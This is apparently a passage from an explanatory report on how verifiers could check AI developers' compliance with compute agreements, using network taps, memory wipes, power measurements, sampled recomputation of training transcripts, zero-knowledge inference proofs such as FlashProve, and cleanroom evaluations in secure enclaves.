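*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing this data would fill 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million, a little under 1% of the price of the chips, so storage alone could use up most of the stricter target. However, the calculation assumes very wasteful data formats, and compression and better packaging could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. Guards, inspections and the evaluation computers would add to the cost.

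### Bandwidth limits

Network equipment outside the chips could limit the traffic as well as record it. Serving customers requires little communication beyond a small group of chips, while training across many groups requires a lot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2024 study by Scher and Thiergart that explores limits based on this difference.

At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 200 bytes per token, a group of 300 chips sends out 120 megabytes per second. If its outside link were limited to that rate, the group could serve customers normally, but sending the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model to another group would take 4.6 hours, far too long for ordinary training across groups. A training run confined to the 300 chips would not need the link, but at 40% utilisation it would take 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

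The bandwidth limit is less useful against training methods that communicate rarely or reinforcement learning, where the chips that generate attempts send out mostly text. It would also have to change when a developer found more efficient ways to serve customers. None of the designs in this section includes a working bandwidth limiter.

### Memory checks and wipes

A developer training a model in secret has to store the unfinished weights. If the verifier can force a cluster to erase all its memory, those weights are lost unless the developer has sent a copy through the tapped cable or hidden one elsewhere. After the erasure, the developer reloads its legitimate work through the same cable, and the tap records the transfer.

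The verifier can't simply trust a machine's report that its memory is empty. Instead, it sends a short random key, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time to answer. A machine that has kept something else has to recalculate the missing data, so the check is sound if:

hashes per second × time allowed < hashes needed to recalculate a missing value

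*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes tests of the method by the engineering company Amodo Design. A processor in the tests computed 40.9 million hashes (the calculations that produce fingerprints) per second, or 40,900 in the allowed millisecond. The test data were designed so that replacing a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

Preparing data with this property takes far more computing than copying random numbers. In one version, the machine had to calculate about 2,000 times as many values as it stored, so filling 130 gigabytes would have taken over 60 hours. Dividing the memory into pieces and filling them in parallel greatly reduced the time.

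The company built a working prototype on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. The prototype erased more than 1,900 of the machine's 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The company also measured speeds on Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results to estimate that wiping a GB200 compute tray, a newer and larger unit, would take 43 minutes, excluding disks. This estimate replaces an earlier result that omitted part of the security requirement. Nobody has yet timed a full wipe of such a tray.

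Disks take much longer to wipe than memory. A one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes to fill, because its speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take over 24 hours. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of the computing time without disks and 14% with them. All connected machines also have to wipe their memory and disks at the same time, or the developer could move data from one to another. Samdorey suggests studying data centres that keep storage separate from the trays, but that storage would still need monitoring.

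A verifier could use a similar timed question to check that a server holds the data its owner has declared. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can detect this difference in an AI cluster.

### Power and other analogue sensors

A power meter on a supply cable needs no access to the chips or their software. Other analogue sensors measure heat, sound or radio emissions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, notes that coarse measurements like these can be an advantage because they reveal fewer commercial secrets. It describes work on recognising workloads from chips' power use as early-stage.

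The meter measures energy, and the verifier wants to know the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The developer controls the first term. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so a few expensive operations can use as much energy as many cheap ones. If the verifier has to accept that the declared work might have been expensive, a developer who runs it cheaply can spend the difference on hidden work:

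hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because A100s do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. For example, if declared 16-bit work takes half the time, hidden 8-bit work in the other half can equal the machine's full 16-bit capacity.

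The 116% is a cautious upper limit that a real schedule might not reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to match an honest run's energy use while hiding at least 41%. With the strictest additional checks, including reruns of the declared work under the observed conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to the developer with a million H100s, the hidden capacity could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. These results also assume that the meter is perfect and the declared work took place, so power measurements can supplement but not replace other evidence.

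Resource accounting combines the two. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared work to learn how much computing it needs, then checks whether the declared work adds up to the machines' capacity. For example, 1,000 chips that can each produce 2,000 tokens per second have a daily capacity of 173 billion tokens. If the records account for only 120 billion, the verifier has to ask what happened to the other 31% of capacity. The developer may reply that its software is inefficient, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved problem. Cankaya mentions ongoing work on this kind of accounting, but its results are unpublished.

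### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would require about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier has to rely on samples. The formula for inspecting a chip register applies here too, with f as the fraction of false records and n as the number of checks:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance is 95%, whether there are a million records in total or a billion. A hundred checks a day have only a 9.5% chance of finding this level of cheating on any one day, but a 95% chance over a month if the cheating continues.

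The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- **Random choice.** The developer can't predict or influence which records the verifier will check.
- **Complete capture.** Every workload leaves a record. The verifier can't sample work that the taps missed.
- **Reliable recognition.** A check on a false record always exposes it. If it works only half the time, the chance with 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

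The number of checks needed depends on f, the training run's share of the records, which may be much smaller than its share of the compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes up 0.8% of the yearly chip-hours in the running example. If it also accounted for 0.8% of the records, about 370 checks would give a 95% chance of finding it. But customer traffic produces vast numbers of records, and a training run may send very little across the boundary. If the run accounted for only one record in 100,000, the verifier would need about 300,000 checks for the same chance. Sampling records in proportion to their compute would reduce this problem, but the verifier would first need reliable figures for the compute behind each record.

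### False alarms

Checks can fail even when nobody has cheated. Stray radiation may flip a bit in memory, or the evaluation software may misjudge an unusual case. Cankaya expects automatic screening of millions of workloads a day. If one check in a million failed in error, five million checks a day would produce five false alarms a day, or more than 1,800 a year.

| Checks per day | Chance of finding 1% false records | Chance of finding 0.1% | Average time between false alarms |
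|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 9 years |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 2.7 years |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 11 months |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 100 days |
| 5,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 5 hours |

A few thousand checks a day are enough to detect large violations, and they produce few false alarms. The verifier needs millions of checks a day only to find very rare events, such as a single banned use of an approved model, so a rule against such events is much harder to enforce.

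Repeating a failed check removes many random errors, since a flipped bit is unlikely to recur. It doesn't help if the software makes the same mistake every time. Both sides would therefore need to test the system before it goes into use and learn which errors are common.

Real hardware failures can also provide cover for cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, or 96 a day among 200,000 chips and 480 among a million. A developer could fake a few more and encode hidden information in the exact moment when each one cuts off an answer. For 200,000 chips, this would leak only about one kilobit a day at the normal failure rate, and the verifier could check for an unusually high failure rate over a longer period.

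False alarms are a risk for the developer too. If the verifier's device is rigged to produce a wrong result, the failed comparison can reveal one bit of secret information. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a maximum number of faults and to investigate if it is exceeded.

### When the risk of being caught deters cheating

The system doesn't have to stop every attempt if the developer wants to keep cheating secret. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary will refrain from cheating if:

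chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A covert attacker has to avoid detection every time, whereas one who doesn't mind discovery can try again after each failure. If a covert attacker switched off a tap, the verifier would notice that the fingerprints had stopped. The attacker therefore has to make the devices produce believable fingerprints that will still pass a check years later.

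With a 95% chance of detection, the loss from being caught only has to be slightly more than the gain to deter a violation. But if the developer can pass off three out of four detections as malfunctions, the effective chance falls to 24%, and the loss has to be more than four times the gain. Treating every mismatch as a violation would be no better, because false alarms would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice, but does not specify the procedure.

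The argument also fails if no penalty outweighs the gain. A state might believe that one secret model would give it a decisive military advantage, or might plan to leave the agreement anyway. A check that exposes the training run months later can't undo it, and by then the state may be strong enough to ignore the penalty.

The chance of detection may also be lower than the verifier thinks, because attackers can build a copy of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret and use only the methods that work. Cankaya replies that they would still have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt. Layering is a strong defence if the layers fail independently, but a single corrupt group of guards could give an attacker access to the taps, the sensors and the evaluation computers.

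## Checking what a training run did

Spot checks on network traffic test separate pieces of work. A verifier who wants to know how a particular model was trained needs a connected history of the run, from the first weights to the last, and a way to test that history afterwards. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips store occasional fingerprints of the weights and the developer store a detailed account of the run. The verifier then repeats parts of the run to check whether following the account produces the same fingerprints.

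### Shavit's scheme

In a large run, each chip's memory holds a piece of the model's weights, called a shard. The shard changes at every training step, so a copy of it captures the state of the run at one moment. The scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and sends a copy of its shard to the developer's storage. It keeps a fingerprint of the copy in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends the fingerprint to a server the verifier trusts.
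2. The developer saves a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the random seeds, the training data in order of use, and regular checkpoints.
3. The developer gives the verifier fingerprints of the transcript and states which transcript explains each shard.
4. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them. An inspector compares the serial number with the register, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering.
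5. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A computer that both sides trust loads the first, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the second. If a chip stored a fingerprint during those steps, the computer also checks the matching shard.
6. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check the actual rule, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

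The chips have to copy the weights at random times because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load different weights just before it. Shavit's example rate is one copy per chip every ten days. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips for 29 days would leave about 290,000 copies, and about 6% of the chips would have none.

The verifier needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. By Shavit's formula, a verifier who inspects about 760 chips a year, out of the hypothetical developer's million, has a 90% chance of catching a run that goes 10^26 FLOP past the threshold. Copies from the first 10^26 FLOP don't prove a violation, since a smaller, permitted run would leave the same ones. A verifier can set its own alarm below the legal threshold to catch smaller violations, but this requires more inspections.

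Shavit also estimated that finding runs of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take around 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit left two problems with the firmware open. Different programs keep the weights in different parts of a chip's memory, so the firmware needs a way to locate what it should copy. It also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Until someone solves the second problem, some chips must be exempt, and the scheme covers only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor. The developer also needs a transcript for every training job on the chips that the verifier samples, including small experiments, because the verifier can't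 tell from one shard whether it belonged to a large run or a small one.

### Forged transcripts

The code, the data and the random seed almost completely determine the millions or billions of numbers in a shard. To hide the real training history, a developer would have to invent another one that produces nearly the same numbers.

Step 5 comes from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who had trained a model. It accepts a segment of the transcript if:

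distance between the recorded checkpoint and the recomputed one < tolerance

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights. Later researchers forged records that passed the original test. Shavit describes the methods available in 2023 as rules of thumb without a proof of security.

Oversight is also harder than settling a dispute over ownership. A thief who claims someone else's model doesn't have the real transcript, while a developer under inspection does, and may be willing to spend more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit therefore proposed that future methods should almost always accept a true transcript, require little work from the verifier, and make a forgery take more than some stated amount of compute. He left finding such a method to other researchers.

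He suggests several precautions in the meantime. The developer could be required to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so that it can't report the second half of a long run as a new run. It could also commit to its data and settings before training, when nobody knows which shards the chips will copy. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, since the developer has to hand over its fingerprints without knowing what the verifier will look for.

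### Proving which data the model learned from

A proof of training data is narrower than a proof of the whole transcript. The developer has to show which data produced the weights, and the verifier has to connect the data to a commitment and then to the model.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that developers use a Merkle tree to commit to their data before training. The developer takes a fingerprint of each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. This value commits the developer to every document. To show that a document belongs to the data set, the developer reveals only the fingerprints on the path from that document to the top, about 34 for 17 billion documents.

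Random samples from the tree are good for learning what the data mostly consist of, but poor for finding rare documents. Suppose a data set of 17 trillion tokens consists of documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 1,000 of the 17 billion documents contain prohibited biological sequences. A random sample of 3,000 documents has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of including any of the 1,000.

For a rule like this, the verifier would do better to search everything inside a trusted computer. A classifier with one billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so reading all 17 trillion tokens takes 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of a run of 10^26 FLOP. This is far less compute than repeating any useful share of the training would need, but the search works only if the classifier can recognise the sequences.

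The search covers only what the developer put in the tree. Recomputation links its contents to the model, because a developer who trained on documents left out of the transcript would normally get weights that differ from the recomputed ones. The tolerance determines how small an omission the verifier can notice. Successful forgeries of proof of learning also show that agreement between checkpoints is not enough to prove that the declared data produced them.

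### The cost of recomputation

The verifier has enough compute to repeat only a sample of the run. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 69 million chip-hours, so recomputing 3% of it takes about 2.1 million.

The table divides the run into 10,000 equal segments and samples them in the same way as the traffic records. A segment is false if the recorded data and code did not produce the recorded change in the weights.

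| Share recomputed | Chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips | Chance of finding a false segment if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If only one is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 million | 29 days | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 3% | 2.1 million | 87 days | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 6.9 million | 289 days | Over 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 100% | 69 million | 8 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 3% check is good evidence against widespread falsification, but it would usually miss a single false segment. In a run that used 17 trillion tokens, that segment would cover 1.7 billion of them.

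Shavit proposes doing this check on a shared cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer could make its own cluster report the expected answer, and it won't send its weights and data to the verifier's machines. On the shared cluster, the verifier supplies the fingerprints and the developer supplies the files. The cluster confirms that they match, repeats the training steps, and reports only whether the transcript passed. A cluster of 3,000 H100s could do the 3% check in 29 days, and the chips would cost $90 million at $30,000 each.

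Checking every run would take much more compute. In the example disclosure where 66% of the developer's million chips work on capabilities research, a 3% check of all that work would use about 20,000 trusted chips all year. Shavit expects the compute needed for checking to grow in proportion to the developer's compute, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. He suggests looking for tests that take less compute and need no retraining. For instance, the verifier could ask for extra checkpoints between two recorded ones. A developer with a true transcript can produce these on its own machines.

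Storage adds to the cost. Ten thousand checkpoints of a model with one trillion parameters take up 20 petabytes at two bytes per parameter. The transcript also needs the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that stores running averages and uses them to decide how far to move each weight. This state can be larger than the weights.

### Why the same run gives different numbers

Two honest repetitions of the same training steps can produce slightly different weights. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

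A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from one run to the next, which can change how the total is rounded. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list three places where this happens in ordinary training: the standard routines for multiplying matrices, the exchange of results between chips, and the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the others. A smaller trusted cluster adds another difference if it divides the sums among fewer chips. Each rounding difference is tiny, but training feeds every result into the next step, so the original run and the rerun gradually diverge.

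The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the difference between honest repetitions, so the verifier also accepts any false segment that ends within that distance. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require more checkpoints. Small differences can also add up over the run, and the cluster never measures the total because it starts each segment from the developer's own checkpoint. In the worst case, all 10,000 segments would deviate in the same direction by just under the tolerance. Every check would then pass, but the final weights would be almost 10,000 times the tolerance away from those of the declared run.

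Bit-exact replay would remove this slack, since a single different bit would then be a failure. For this, the transcript has to fix everything that affects rounding:

- the type of chip and the software versions
- the number format
- the way the program divides work among chips
- the order of every sum
- the state of the optimiser and of each random-number generator

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slowed training of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The same slowdown would add 1.1 to 5.7 million chip-hours to a run of 69 million, so exactness could take more compute than the 3% check it supports. Developers often split single layers of large models across chips, which makes exactness harder to achieve. The existing fixed-order settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between those chips, and the paper proposes writing a new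 routine instead.

### Replaying reinforcement learning

A developer can fix pre-training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data, and each batch of attempts depends on the model's current weights. Shavit notes that it is not obvious how a developer could commit to such data beforehand.

One option is to record the attempts and their scores, and repeat only the steps that adjust the weights. That confirms what the model learned from the recorded attempts, but not that the model produced them. It also leaves much of the compute unchecked. In the earlier example of a model that generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on a quarter of them, adjusting the weights took less than half of the compute (1.5 × 10^25 of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP).

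Regenerating the attempts is fragile because changing one token changes every later one, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, a paper on proving what a language model computed. A rounding error could therefore change the rest of an attempt at a maths problem, and the grader might then give it a different score. The verifier can avoid this by feeding the recorded attempt back into the right checkpoint and checking whether each token was a plausible choice. Solberg describes a similar method from 2025, TOPLOC, which compares features of the model's internal values. Such checks are approximate, so the verifier must again decide how much difference to tolerate.

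Tools make the transcript depend on things outside the model. If the model runs code, the developer can save the program that executed the code and rerun it. A search engine or another company's website may give a different answer next week, and a human rater can't repeat a judgement exactly. For these, the transcript has to include the original replies, which the verifier treats as data. Replaying them can confirm how the model responded to a reply, but the verifier needs other evidence that the tool sent it. Network taps can provide this evidence for traffic that crosses the edge of the cluster, but not for a tool that runs inside it.

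The transcript should also include the grader, along with its weights if it is a model. If the training program sends out new weights while attempts are under way, the developer has to record which version produced each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their scheme for now, although they acknowledge that frontier capabilities increasingly depend on it.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

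With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not need a trusted cluster. The developer does the extra computing on its own machines and produces a file, which the verifier checks with a short program. If the program accepts the file, the developer almost certainly did the computation as claimed, and the verifier has learned nothing else about the secret inputs.

An old test for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) gives an idea of why checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Most of a neural network's work consists of such multiplications. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication again the ordinary way takes 10^12 small multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and test whether:

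A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3 × 10^8. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2 billion, a wrong C has at most about a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

In this simple test, the verifier sees all three matrices. Proof systems for neural networks apply related tests to values that the developer has committed to but not revealed, and they reduce millions of equations to a few random combinations. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer uses random numbers to mask the values it has to disclose.

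These methods work on whole numbers, but AI chips mostly use rounded decimals. Solberg explains that the developer therefore has to define an integer version of the model, with a fixed rule for every rounding step, and then serve that version. A proof about the integer version does not cover the ordinary one.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters on each token (about 17 billion of about 400 billion).

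The provider first spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which can be used for roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads this 6.5 MB commitment once. Each 1,024-token request then comes with a proof of about 19 MB, which takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Checking does not require a GPU.

When making proofs, one H100 handles about 110 tokens per second. Help Net Security reports that proving takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary processing across the benchmark runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. At that load, proving one request in a hundred would nearly double a provider's computing, while proving one in ten thousand would add less than 1%. A verifier could therefore demand proofs for only a few requests, chosen after the provider had committed to its answers.

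Earlier systems were much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that an older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Another system may be able to handle a larger model than FlashProve's, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

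Solberg explains that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional policy checks every token of a reply but accepts tokens other than the top choice. Neither policy checks random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to select tokens.

The proof also concerns an integer version of a model whose weights a third party had compressed to 4 bits. On two sets of text, this version's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If differences occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a consistent result, that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A mismatch is therefore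 evidence that a provider swapped the model only if the provider had promised to serve the integer version.

Part of the guarantee depends on software that nobody has formally proved correct. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also used it to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address.

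Solberg's own system, Sable, has different trade-offs. It proves a whole reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence for a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 44 tokens per second. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and around 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open models or auditors who are allowed to see the weights. Its integer model is also less accurate, with a perplexity 8.3% higher than the 16-bit original's.

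Song (2026), an independent researcher working alone, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove answers from ordinary floating-point serving, without requiring an integer model. The main reported proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the complete proof with a lighter check based on sampling.

### Proofs of training

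FlashProve can show that certain weights produced an answer, but not which data, code or compute produced those weights. If the fingerprint in a FlashProve commitment matched the final checkpoint of a verified transcript, the two checks together would connect an answer to its training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated this combination.

Training is harder to prove because the proof has to cover the calculation of every adjustment as well as the predictions, and a frontier run repeats this over a huge number of steps. The largest training proof in the June 2026 survey by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters. The system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove that step, which used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Proving a million such steps in sequence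 would take almost eight years, and each would still involve far less work than a step of frontier pre-training.

The same survey cites an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much compute as the training itself. At that rate, the hypothetical developer would take about 4,000 years to prove one run of 10^26 FLOP, using all one million of its chips.

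Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this overhead by proving only random samples of the calculation. The developer would commit to its data, initial weights and model design before the run. During the run, it would publish fingerprints of selected intermediate results, and a network tap would record the traffic between servers. If the verifier challenged a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary GPUs and prove that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation agree with the earlier fingerprints. The proof would cover the actual floating-point arithmetic, so the developer could keep its usual number formats.

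The paper estimates that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype could be ready within about three years. Nobody has measured the complete system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design assumes bit-exact replay and excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres and the traffic between chips in the same server, so it would not cover many frontier runs. For now, recomputation on a trusted cluster looks like the more realistic way to check training, despite its tolerance problem. Zero-knowledge proofs look more useful for checking which model gave an answer.

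### What a verified transcript leaves unknown

An accurate transcript describes only one run, and the developer may have trained another model on exempt chips, on older hardware without the right firmware, or on a cluster that the verifier hasn't found. Even if the transcript matches the shards perfectly, that is no evidence about chips that stored no shards.

A training transcript doesn't necessarily show where its contents came from. It can contain the exact text the model learned from without showing whether a person or a stronger model wrote it. If the run started from existing weights, the verifier also needs the transcript of the run that produced them.

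The record also ends at the final checkpoint, so it doesn't cover any fine-tuning the developer does the next day. Copies of a dangerous model may spread before a month-long check is over. If the verifier wants to step in before a run is complete, Shavit suggests sampling chips throughout the run, with a lower alarm threshold.

Even someone who read the whole transcript could not reliably predict what the model will do. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average prediction error falls as compute grows, but Shavit notes that they can't yet predict specific abilities this way. A data set that looks harmless may still produce a model that is good at finding security flaws. Shavit's scheme therefore includes running agreed tests on the final weights inside the trusted cluster, sometimes after fine-tuning the model on a task to see how much untapped ability it has.

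## How a cleanroom evaluation works

Ideally, testing what a model can do would expose neither the developer's weights nor the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and explores solutions based on cryptography and special hardware.

Test questions can leak even when nobody means to cheat. If an evaluator sends them through the developer's ordinary online service, they arrive on the developer's computers as readable text and may end up in the training data for a later model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep logs, but the evaluator has to trust it to keep that promise.

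*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, until recently, either the evaluator had to give the developer the questions or the developer had to give the evaluator the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

Tests that need deeper access to a model put more of the developer's secrets at risk. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers. White-box access includes the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. Grey-box access is in between. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers and evaluators agree on what these terms mean, so both know what access the developer is promising.

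### A guarded room, an enclave or a sealed facility

The simplest cleanroom is a guarded room at the developer's site. The evaluator's staff work on the developer's machines, under supervision and without their own devices. They can change the test as they go and ask engineers about odd results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluations are common in industries such as nuclear power, but that in most outside evaluations of frontier AI, the evaluators have had no access to the developer's live internal systems. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time.

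A guarded room protects the weights well but the questions poorly, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. The evaluator also has little evidence that the machine loaded the declared model.

With a secure enclave, both sides send encrypted files to a shared machine, and the chip's protections take the place of the guards. The evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the machine's owner. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining danger as collusion between the manufacturer and the cloud company that runs the machine. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) warns that users of confidential computing still face some risks even if suppliers follow all of the agency's guidelines. An enclave is also less flexible than a room full of people, since both sides have to approve the code before it runs.

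An air-gapped facility has no connection to outside networks except for a few guarded links. Each side supplies some of the computers and watches the building, so neither controls the facility alone. This design suits rival states that would not accept an American manufacturer's signature as proof. It is also the most expensive of these options, and nobody has built one for AI.

For a company under domestic law, an enclave looks like the most practical choice for tests that a regulator wants to repeat. A guarded room is better for open-ended investigation, when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for.

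### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a regulator lets the hypothetical developer release a new model only if the model correctly answers fewer than 200 of 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons. The steps below combine Trask and colleagues' procedure with the commitments that verifiers use to check training.

1. The two sides agree on the code. The developer supplies a mock model with the same interface as the real one, and the evaluator writes the test against it. They also settle how many attempts the model gets at each question, how the program grades the answers and what may leave the enclave.
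2. The developer gives the evaluator a fingerprint of the weights, and the evaluator gives the developer a fingerprint of the questions. Neither can now swap its files without the other noticing.
3. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. Each side asks for an attestation report and checks it. The report includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so each side knows that its encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.
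4. Each side sends its files over the encrypted connection. The program inside fingerprints them and stops if they don't match the commitments.
5. Both sides approve the run, and the test starts. The enclave's operating system has no screen, keyboard or remote login.
6. A filter that both sides have read reduces the results to the agreed form, such as "fewer than 200", and discards the rest.
7. The enclave signs a record that contains the result and the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. The regulator can later check which model took which test.
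8. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory. Anything left in memory or on the disk is unreadable without the key.

The developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's grading method may themselves be trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions. It can be less sure that the hidden code runs the model the way customers would use it, because approved operations can also change a model's answers.

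Trask and colleagues want every layer above the chip's own firmware to be built from public code that always produces the same file, so that the attestation check is meaningful. A single honest outsider can then expose a substituted program by rebuilding the software and getting a measurement that differs from the attested one.

Whoever rents the machine can switch it off, so a developer who rents it could stop a test before a bad result came out. The evaluator should therefore log every run that starts, including those that don't finish.

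### Pilots by laboratories and government institutes

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested an enclave evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes this as the first practical test, to OpenMined's knowledge, of the H100's enclave for an evaluation between two organisations. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. Once both were in the enclave, the evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that a company and a government body could jointly approve each computation, but it did not involve any real secrets.

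Google DeepMind put its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through a cleanroom evaluation in August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit evaluation institute, tested the model on unpublished questions from the industry body MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in a local context. The AVERI test ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

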